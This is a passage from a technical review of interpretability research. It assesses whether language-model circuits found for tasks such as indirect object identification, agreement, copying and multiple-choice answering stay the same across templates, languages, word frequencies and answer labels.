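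Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two orders upstream of the same head. But we would also expect a negative similarity from a single mechanism. In Wang and colleagues' account, the S-Inhibition heads signal to the Name Movers where the repeated name first appeared. This position is the second name in ABBA prompts and the first in BABA prompts, so one circuit would have to send opposite position signals for the two orders.

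The stronger evidence for two mechanisms is that the ABBA signals don't look like a mirror image of the BABA signals. If they did, head 8.6 would write something like "first item in a pair". But this evidence depends on the descriptions of the signals, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive but not conclusive. A second language model could use the descriptions to tell strong examples from random text better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

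The main claim was softened between versions of the paper. The abstract of the first version, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026), stated that "there is no single circuit for IOI in any model". The abstract of the later version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refers instead to the "sensitivity" of IOI circuits to prompt structure, although captions in its appendix still contrast distinct circuit families with "a single universal IOI circuit". The softer wording fits the results better, because in GPT-2 small, whether two prompts share a circuit depends on whether researchers count heads or signals.

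The post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an earlier sign of the same dependence on name order. A sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for IOI when the researchers tested it on all prompts together, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. Averaging over both orders had made the feature look like part of the mechanism for the whole task.

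### The same task in four languages

Translation changes the wording far more than a new template does. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four sentence patterns and both name orders, and traced the circuits for them in the multilingual model mGPT and in Gemma-2 2B. Mostly the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in all four languages.

The signals were more specific. In mGPT, prompts grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. In Gemma-2 2B, prompts grouped by language but not by name order.

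More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Across the six language pairs in mGPT, the average distance between circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with the syntactic distance between the languages and 0.88 with their distance in the family tree. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Six pairs is a very small sample, and related languages also share spellings and word pieces, which could make the signals similar for reasons largely unrelated to grammar.

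### Two groups of agreement templates

The sharpest split between templates appears in subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue a phrase such as "The book on the table" with a singular verb. Wu and colleagues used 15 constructions, each in a singular and a plural version, and found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. Their search method, CEAP, refines EAP-IG. Both methods move the input gradually from the corrupt prompt to the clean one and track how sensitive the output is to each edge. EAP-IG multiplies the average sensitivity by the edge's total change, while CEAP weights the sensitivity at each step by how much the edge changed in that step. This makes CEAP's circuits more stable under resampling.

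They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group, but hardly at all between groups. Noise in the individual circuits can't easily explain this, because it would also have lowered the overlap within the groups.

But the location of the relevant noun might explain why the circuits differ. In six of the 15 constructions, the noun that decides the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", where the next word could be "likes". In the other nine, it comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and". An attention head has to move the grammatical number of "senators" to the last position, whereas that of "parent" is already there. A model that followed the single rule "agree with the subject" would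 therefore still need different edges for the two cases.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues tried circuits of up to 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total, without reaching their target faithfulness. Their greater-than prompts all use the same sentence, "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", and the templates seem to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. Circuits for the digits 1 to 9 formed a smooth continuum instead of separate clusters. This suggests that circuits vary with a prompt's content, but it can't show what happens when the wording changes.

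### An intervention that seemed to backfire

If templates have separate circuits, changing a model's behaviour through a circuit found on one template could fail on another. Wu and colleagues compared two agreement prompts whose circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, an intersection over union of 0.126. They ran each circuit on both prompts and measured the probability of correct verb forms minus that of incorrect ones.

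| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on this prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

With the circuit from the "senators" prompt, the model favoured the wrong verb form on the "teachers" prompt. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the intervention pushed the model in the opposite of the intended direction.

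The result may be less striking than it looks. The corrupt prompt, "The teachers the parents", takes a plural verb, so even an empty circuit would probably have a negative score. Without the score on the corrupt prompt, we can't tell whether the transferred circuit pushed the model toward the wrong verb form or had no effect.

Transfer worked much better in the other direction. The circuit from the "teachers" prompt scored 0.257 on the "senators" prompt, more than 70% of the full model's score, despite the low overlap. Larger transfer tests between variants better show which outcome is typical.

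### Sparse models

Models may form a separate circuit for each template because they have many parameters to spare. Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and found that these models have smaller task circuits. Wu and colleagues asked whether the circuits are smaller because sparsity forces a model to merge its template circuits. They tested two coding tasks: closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif" in Python.

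Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. Cutting the number of nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the average overlap between templates from 0.306 to 0.342 for quotation marks, and from 0.363 to 0.450 for else/elif. But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, about as much as the overlap between quotation-mark templates. A model with fewer nonzero weights may have to use each one for more purposes, so the overlap could grow without the templates' circuits merging.

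A comparison with ordinary dense models is also discouraging for the merging hypothesis. The dense model closest to a sparse one in prediction error had an overlap of 0.369 for quotation marks, compared with 0.312 in the sparse model. For else/elif, the overlap was almost equal, at 0.393 in the dense model and 0.392 in the sparse one. Wu and colleagues found that overlap was mostly lower still in models with sparse activations as well as sparse weights.

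Even in the sparse models, though, the templates' circuits overlap far more than random circuits of the same size would (about 0.03). The results also don't show the near-total separation found in the agreement task.

### Is a complete task circuit out of reach?

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". They reason that different templates activate different circuits, and that people can express a task in an effectively unlimited number of templates, so researchers can't test them all. If they are right, nobody can reliably predict how changing a task circuit will affect prompts with an unseen template.

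The conclusion about prediction seems right as a warning, but an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. Wu and colleagues' 30 agreement templates form two groups in GPT-2 small, and Franco and colleagues' 30 combinations of wording and name order also form two. If new templates kept falling into known groups, a short list of circuits could cover the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet predict which group a new template will join, which is the harder problem. They suggest using the concentration of template circuits to judge how confident to be in an intervention.

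They also argue that models use redundant algorithms. They informally define a task as a set of prompts that a person can handle with one algorithm, so a single circuit should be enough for it. A model with several circuits for one task must then contain something like the rule "for template A, use algorithm A; for template B, use algorithm B". They link this to the idea that intelligence is a form of compression, and infer that such a model is less intelligent than it could be.

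The case depends on inferring different algorithms from different circuits, and I don't think the evidence supports that inference. Different sets of edges can implement the same algorithm. A model might have spare edges that do the same work, or it might need other edges because a word has moved, as in the agreement task. But even if a single algorithm could solve a task, the model might use several.

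Wu and colleagues themselves distinguish the function a circuit computes from the algorithm it uses, and call faithfulness a crude surrogate for agreement between algorithms. A circuit may match the model's output on a single prompt but compute a very different function on others. Since they selected their circuits by score and checked them by faithfulness, differences between those circuits can't establish that the model has separate algorithms.

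To support that claim, researchers would need to show that the signals have different meanings or that the templates respond differently to the same intervention. Franco and colleagues' analysis of head 9.9 provides some of this evidence, with the reservations above. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompting shared, on average, 73% of a class of task-related heads, and that those heads produced the same outputs in both styles.

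### Explaining single queries

One practical response is to look for circuits that cover less than the whole task. Franco and colleagues propose studying families of similar prompts, with one representative circuit for each family. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, go further and look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. This lets them study realistic questions that have no suitable set of templates, such as those in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects.

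Such a circuit is hard to find because scores from a single prompt are noisy. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found on individual IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one found on the whole dataset recovered about 65%. On MMLU astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 386,713 edges to beat a random selection.

The usual faithfulness score also becomes unstable, because its denominator can be close to zero for a single question. Wu and Barez replace it with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

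NDF = 1 − min(|L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(corrupt)|, 1)

Here L is the preference for the right answer, and L(corrupt) is the full model's preference on the corrupt prompt. NDF is 1 when the circuit matches the model and falls towards 0 as it deviates in either direction. In one example, L was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the full model on the corrupt prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual faithfulness score was 2.15, which could be mistaken for success, but NDF was 0 because the circuit's error was larger than the effect it was meant to explain.

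To find better circuits, Wu and Barez had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They scored the model's edges on the original and on every paraphrase, built ten circuits, and kept the one with the highest NDF on the original. Across nine MMLU subjects, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found by scoring only the original question needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level.

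Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question that defines success inflates the result. This doesn't account for most of the gain, though, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The circuits also explain only part of how the model answers. They mainly capture how the question and the answer options interact, because the corrupt version of each question keeps the options and replaces the question itself with "Which is the most possible answer?"

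Some evidence suggests that the circuits are useful for changing behaviour. Wu and Barez used 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small was strongly biased towards the stereotypical pronoun, "he" or "she". Removing the gender-related features they found in each prompt's best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit. They conclude that a higher NDF goes with a more useful circuit.

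In Wu and Barez's experiments, a circuit found on a paraphrase often explains the original question better than the circuit found on the question itself. This is also a reason to doubt that every rewording has its own circuit, because if it did, the original question's circuit should explain that question best. Wu and Barez attribute the result to noise in the scores. Paraphrases give slightly different rankings of similar edges, and some of those rankings happen to yield a better circuit.

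One test for a common core used IOI, where the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset. It compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one found on a single prompt, one on each of five paraphrases, and one on the whole dataset. Sixty-six edges appeared in all seven. Seven random circuits of that size would almost never have even one edge in common.

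## The case that different-looking circuits do the same work

A language model often has several routes for the same information, and a search that keeps only some of them may keep different ones each time. If so, low overlap between two templates' circuits would be poor evidence that the model handles the templates differently. Makou and colleagues tested this idea by varying only how common the words in the prompts were, which shouldn't change the mechanism. They then checked whether the circuits differed and whether any differences affected what the circuits could do.

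### Copying rare and common words

Each prompt in their main task is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target, ten filler words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. Grammar and meaning don't help, so it has to find where the five words first appeared and copy what followed them. In the corrupt version, random words replace the repeated five.

Makou and colleagues grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. All the words in a prompt came from one band, except in a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per condition with fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copied correctly on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band, and the smallest on 30–67%.

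| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own band | Circuit's accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit found for copying words in one frequency band works nearly as well on the other bands as on its own, even though the circuits for different bands contain many different edges. Nearly two-thirds of the combined edges of a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit appear in only one of the two. This could suggest that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism, but two circuits for the same band differ almost as much. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

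Transfer in Pythia-1.4b was asymmetric, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are slightly larger and contain most of the edges in the others.

### What the differing edges do

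Makou and colleagues then separated the edges that appeared in all five conditions (the universal core) from those specific to one band. They added each band's specific edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. Random edges added only 1–3 percentage points.

This result may be less informative than it sounds. The reported gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit (76 points in Pythia-1.4b), but the same paper reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added sets therefore probably included all of a band's edges outside the core. Many of those edges also appear in other bands' circuits, so it wouldn't be surprising if they helped on other bands. The transfer of whole circuits is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which edges were in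 the added sets.

The original band kept a small advantage of 1.6–2.9 points. The researchers attribute it to their usual ablation method, which substitutes values from the corrupt prompt, because the advantage nearly vanished when they set ablated activations to zero. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, leaving little accuracy to compare. When the researchers substituted averages instead, the advantage wasn't statistically significant, but the estimates ran as high as 6.9 points. The original band may therefore still have a slight advantage.

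The universal core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. When Makou and colleagues also kept edges that appeared in three or four of the five conditions, the enlarged core closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. But in Pythia-1.4b, even the enlarged cores were only loosely shared, with an overlap of 0.656 between different bands. The copying heads were the most stable part. The universal core contained 85% to 100% of the standard mechanism, in which previous-token heads pass information to induction heads.

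ACDC's pruning can produce different circuits that do the same work. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one does little harm, but removing both does a lot. ACDC therefore drops the first one it tests and keeps the other. When an edge's effect is close to the threshold, a small change in the prompts can change whether ACDC keeps it. In support of this, EAP-IG ranked 59–84% of the band-specific edges too low to enter a circuit of the same size.

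The model may also have several complete routes for copying, but this is less clear. Makou and colleagues consider it compatible with their results but unproven, since they didn't ablate competing circuits separately in the full model.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The result depends on whether researchers test a circuit with edge-level or source-level evaluation. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry information from the intact prompt. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges.

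Suppose head A can send its output to 20 later components, and the search selected only the edge from A to B. An edge-level test gives B A's normal output and gives the other 19 components A's output on the corrupt prompt. A source-level test gives all 20 the normal output. If the answer also depends on the edge from A to C, the circuit will fail the edge-level test but may pass the source-level test.

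For the universal core in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. That gap of 85 percentage points compares with 22 points in Pythia-70m. Makou and colleagues note that most circuit studies keep whole components, as source-level evaluation does. A transfer test that keeps whole components could succeed because of edges that neither circuit contains, so they recommend edge-level scores for comparing circuits.

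### Swapping internal states

Makou and colleagues also compared the bands without using the circuits, by means of interchange interventions. They took two prompts from different bands, with different targets, and ran the model on the first while replacing its residual stream at the last position with that from the second. The swap counted as a success if the model then output the second prompt's target.

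In the four larger models, swaps between bands succeeded at least 94% of the time at the best layer, and their success rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band. Makou and colleagues conclude that the internal states are interchangeable.

However, the swap worked best at a late layer in every model, and at the last layer in three of the five. By then the model has mostly finished computing its answer, so replacing the whole residual stream also replaces the answer. The swap would work even if the model had found the two targets by different mechanisms. No swap succeeded in the first three layers, before the copying happened. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the answers share a format than that the model computes them the same way.

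Word frequency had one clear effect. When the researchers decoded a prediction from each layer, the prediction settled later for rare words (at 78–90% of the model's depth) than for common ones (61–72%). They could not identify the cause.

### A task with two real mechanisms

To check whether the tests could detect a real difference between circuits, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads impaired copying but not recall, while removing MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying, so the two rules relied on different components.

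In those six models, the same procedure detected the difference. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule but 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, but the control is an easy case because one rule needs attention and the other needs MLP blocks. Two templates might instead use the same heads with different signals between them, as Franco and colleagues found for Name Mover 9.9. The control doesn't show that the procedure could detect that kind of difference.

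### The agreement replication

Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, again with 75 circuits. Each prompt had a subject followed by a noun of the opposite grammatical number, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". Three frequency bands could be matched for word length.

Circuits did better on their own band by only 0.2–1.9 points, and the advantage was statistically significant in just one model, Pythia-410m. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6–103.8% of the full circuits' accuracy. Overlap between bands (0.54–0.84) was close to overlap within them (0.59–0.91), so there was little apparent specialization.

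By contrast, Wu and colleagues' agreement circuits split into two nearly separate groups when the sentence construction varied. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and search methods, but sentence construction seems to matter far more than how common the nouns are.

### Word frequency is not wording

All the prompts in the main copying experiment have the same layout, and copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one. The experiment is therefore most useful for measuring false alarms, or how different two circuits can look when there is little reason to expect two mechanisms. Rewording a prompt, by contrast, can move the important words, add a clause or change which word the model must attend to, and any of these changes could require different edges.

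Frequency lowered the overlap by only 0.013–0.032 beyond the variation between repeated searches. Noise in the search could explain a gap that small, but it doesn't necessarily explain template clusters whose circuits are similar within each cluster and very different between clusters. In that respect, the agreement templates look more like the task with two real mechanisms.

ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once. If two conditions use the same edge at different positions, their circuits will look alike and transfer well. This was a minor problem for the copying-task prompts, which were of identical length, but it could hide differences between templates.

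In a small test that came closer to a change of wording, Makou and colleagues removed the ten filler words from the prompts for Pythia-160m, which shortened them without changing the rule. The circuits for short and standard prompts had an overlap of 0.539. The standard circuit outscored the short-prompt circuit on both short prompts (88.9% to 82.7%) and standard prompts (92.4% to 80.4%). Transfer between the two prompt types was good but uneven. With more varied rewordings, Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail on one another's prompts.

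### How different two faithful circuits can be

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for circuits that differ, whereas Makou and colleagues did not control how much their circuits overlapped. Chen, Jin and colleagues used DiscoGP, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

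On IOI in GPT-2, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the other name on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of benchmark prompts, the two circuits for each set overlapped by 5.1–11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91.3% accurate.

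Chen and colleagues also prove that such pairs exist in a simplified model. Each edge adds a small amount to the final scores, and the number of sets of edges grows exponentially with the size of the model, so many different sets must add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer scores clearly higher than the others, the small differences between these totals won't change the model's answer.

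They conclude that each discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task. But the search accepts any set of edges that ranks the right name first, whether or not the full model relies on it. Learning which of some 32,000 edges to keep is a little like training, so the search could assemble a route the model doesn't normally use.

An experiment with another method, Edge Pruning, suggests that circuits overlap more when they have to imitate the model more closely. When the circuits only had to get the name right, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter objective retains edges that serve the output in general rather than the task.

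Circuits from repeated searches also had more in common than their small overlap suggests. Twenty searches with the penalty produced IOI circuits of about 930 edges each, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. With those 11 edges alone, the model answered more than 90% of prompts correctly, and with just three of them it answered 86.7% correctly.

The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In this circuit the head receives nothing that could guide its attention, so it should attend about equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so John's score would fall further. If that is how it works, the circuit mostly just counts names. It could not distinguish the two names on Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO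 prompts, and it would favour "John" on TripleIO.

When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from circuits they had already found, average accuracy on IOI fell to 52.3%. New searches that prohibited those edges produced no circuit with accuracy above 80%. When they treated ABBA and BABA prompts as separate tasks, however, they found sparse circuits that worked without the edges, and they infer that no edge is essential. But the right answer on ABBA prompts is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed without detecting that a name repeats. At least some of the variety among circuits probably comes from prompts too uniform to rule out such shortcuts.

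### Groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked similar questions about single neurons in MLP blocks. The main experiment used questions that need two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character.

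With this change, Qwen3-1.7B began its answer with the intermediate step on 9 of 11 questions, Llama-3.2-1B on 9 of 11 and Gemma-3-1B on 8 of 10. Random neurons never had that effect. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

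Two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such pairs were more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

Subsets of neurons that had a strong effect on the original wording also had a strong effect on paraphrases, with a rank correlation of 0.97–0.98. The same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions. This is encouraging evidence of reuse across wordings, but it comes from at most 11 questions per model, with only two paraphrases of each.

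A second experiment shows why transfer alone isn't enough evidence. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and the effect carried over to both paraphrases and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The model needed these neurons, but their values were nearly constant and carried no detectable information about the particular city. High overlap between circuits is also weak evidence, because whole components can be just as unspecific. Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks overlap substantially because they contain largely the same MLP blocks.

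### Searching for circuits that survive rewording

The simplest way to reduce noise is to repeat the search. Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times on fresh prompts and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. In the copying task, combining runs this way raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But repetition can't remove an edge that matters only because of the template, since every run uses the same template.

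In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases in the circuit search itself. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), takes 100 prompts per task and five paraphrases of each. It computes how small changes in the model's weights would affect the task's loss, and averages the results over each prompt's five paraphrases. Within each layer, it looks for patterns that recur across the 100 averages and ranks attention heads and MLP weights by their share in those patterns. The ranking requires no counterfactual prompts.

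The researchers tested SCA on twelve tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten heads SCA ranks highest all belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as do the ten EAP-IG ranks highest. Over the full ranking, SCA's average precision is 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for EAP and its variants. The shortfall is mainly in Induction and Duplicate Token heads.

The evidence for greater consistency is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the loss responded more similarly to paraphrases of one prompt than to different prompts. The average distance between paraphrases was 0.13 to 0.81 times the average distance between different prompts, depending on the task, and 0.57 times for IOI. The IOI ranking was also stable, with average precision between 0.651 and 0.677 as the number of paraphrases varied from 2 to 15. But average precision was highest with two paraphrases, and we would expect more paraphrases to help if the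 method's accuracy came from averaging over wordings.

Neither result comes from comparing circuits found on separate sets of paraphrases, which would be the direct test. The rewordings, which a language model drafted as templates, are also fairly mild, since each had to keep the prompt's last token and mention the key names or numbers as often as the original did.

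## The case that parts carry over but their description does not: multiple-choice letter heads

A component can keep affecting a model's answers on new prompts even when the description of what it computes no longer holds. For example, GPT-2 small reuses the IOI heads on prompts that their supposed algorithm can't solve. The multiple-choice case is more detailed because researchers described the heads that output the answer's letter and then changed the letters.

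An early form of the problem appeared in BERT, a language model that represents sentences as vectors instead of continuing them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to learn what neurons in its last layer encode by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences included several that began with a date. In novels, they included sentences about characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

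Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But the annotators also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. The researchers explain that each corpus occupies its own region of the space and that neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore have something in common, but what they share depends on the corpus. The researchers recommend testing interpretations on several datasets.

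They did not intervene on the neurons, so their study can't show whether neuron 221 affected anything BERT did. Research on multiple-choice heads adds evidence from interventions.

### How Chinchilla chooses a letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. Each prompt began with a sentence about a knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions on the topic, followed by a question from MMLU and its four options on separate lines, labelled (A) to (D). It ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be the correct letter.

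To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step, which seems to be hard for smaller models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The largest model scored 68% with letters and 65% with option text.

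To find the components that produce the answer letter, the researchers calculated how much each head and MLP block directly added to the logits of A, B, C and D, then subtracted the average over the four letters so that a component that raised all four equally scored zero. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter. Patching the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question, so the components have a causal role.

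Some heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the last token to the label of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attend to all the labels about equally, favour one fixed letter, or seem to amplify information that is already present.

A label can't contain information about the option that follows it, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. The correct letter heads therefore need another source of information about which label to attend to. Lieberum and colleagues traced this information mainly to head 24.18, one of several "content gatherers" that attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text.

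### Three dimensions and a hypothesis

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and copies a value vector from wherever the two match well. Lieberum and colleagues ran 1,024 prompts and collected each correct letter head's queries at the last token and its keys and values at the labels. They subtracted the average query and key, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors varied most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variance in the queries and keys, and 80–90% in the values.

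They then reduced the queries and keys from one question to these three dimensions and patched the resulting attention into a run on another question. This worked as well as patching the full attention. The keys for the four labels formed a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right answer.

Four cluster centres always fit in three dimensions once we subtract their average, so the compression is less surprising than it sounds. The compression shows that the heads need little more than the differences between the four labels, but it doesn't show what those differences represent. The second option in these prompts is always labelled B, so a head that picks out "the second item in a list" behaves exactly like one that picks out "B".

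Lieberum and colleagues hypothesized that the queries and keys encode "Nth item in a list". To test this, they changed the prompts and checked whether the three dimensions found on ordinary prompts still worked:

- Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the opening sentence.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed attention recovered only a third to half of the loss (a measure of how little probability the model gives the right label).
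- With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute.

The keys for random letters pointed in much the same directions as those for A to D but were closer to the average, so they gave the heads a weaker signal. The signal was weaker still for numbers. The researchers infer that the heads use both a fairly general feature for position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

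They also tried to summarize a correct letter head as a short computer program, with variables for each label's item number and the correct item number. They call these variable names accurate only to a first approximation, because "item number" suggests that the choice of labels doesn't matter. They expect this inaccuracy to matter for unusual prompts, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same components on artificial questions that asked which option matched a given word, so the components carried over well to different content. But the description of these components failed when the researchers changed the option labels, which are part of the template.

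Replacing the answer letters with numbers is a poor test of the view that parts carry over, because the heads no longer helped either. The researchers also had to write "1:" instead of "(1)", because the model reads "(1)" as a single token, and to reword the end of the prompt. Any of these changes might have contributed to the failure.

The result for random letters also has more than one explanation. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that Chinchilla may have seen few lists with such labels, so a single list-position feature could be weaker there. A better test would shuffle the familiar letters, for example by labelling the second option D, so that position and letter identify different options.

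### Shuffled and unfamiliar labels in later models

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) ran this kind of test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations) to identify the winning option in school science questions with ordinary labels. They then shuffled the labels without moving the options' text.

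At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, the reverse was true. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and later look up its label. They relate this to earlier evidence from Mueller and colleagues that models compute an index for the right option and use it to find the symbol.

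This supports the "Nth item" part of the Chinchilla account, but Llama and Qwen differ. At the label tokens, Llama's activations mainly reflected each option's place in the list. Shuffling the letters substantially rearranged Qwen's activations, which suggests that position and alphabetical order are entangled in that model.

It's also unclear whether the models use the early signal. When Wong and colleagues patched the information that the probes had read at the line break, the answer hardly changed, whereas the same intervention at the final opening bracket had a large effect. The models might read the winner from several earlier positions, so patching one might not be enough to change the answer, but a probe's success alone can't show that the models use the signal.

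In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) labelled answer options with unfamiliar sets of letters (Q, Z, R and X, or O, E, B and P) and decoded a prediction from each layer at the last token. Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although the prompt did not use those labels. Olmo switched to the right set at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. When the labels were 1 to 4, the letters A to D received almost no probability.

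Patching may overstate how late Olmo settles on unfamiliar labels. When the researchers moved the right answer among A, B, C and D, patching identified layer 24, and a single head within it. When they changed the labels to random letters, it identified layer 29, but it also identified layer 29 for numbers, where there was no detour. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 might encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol found there. If so, layer 24 could have the same role with any labels, and part of the apparent delay would come from changing the symbol instead of the position.

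In models that also process images, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found that the same heads can work better with some labels than others. They identified heads in Qwen2.5-VL that attend strongly to the option labels, and measured the margin between the largest and second-largest attention weights on those labels. These are the results on V*Bench, a set of questions about images:

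| Labels | Average attention margin | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
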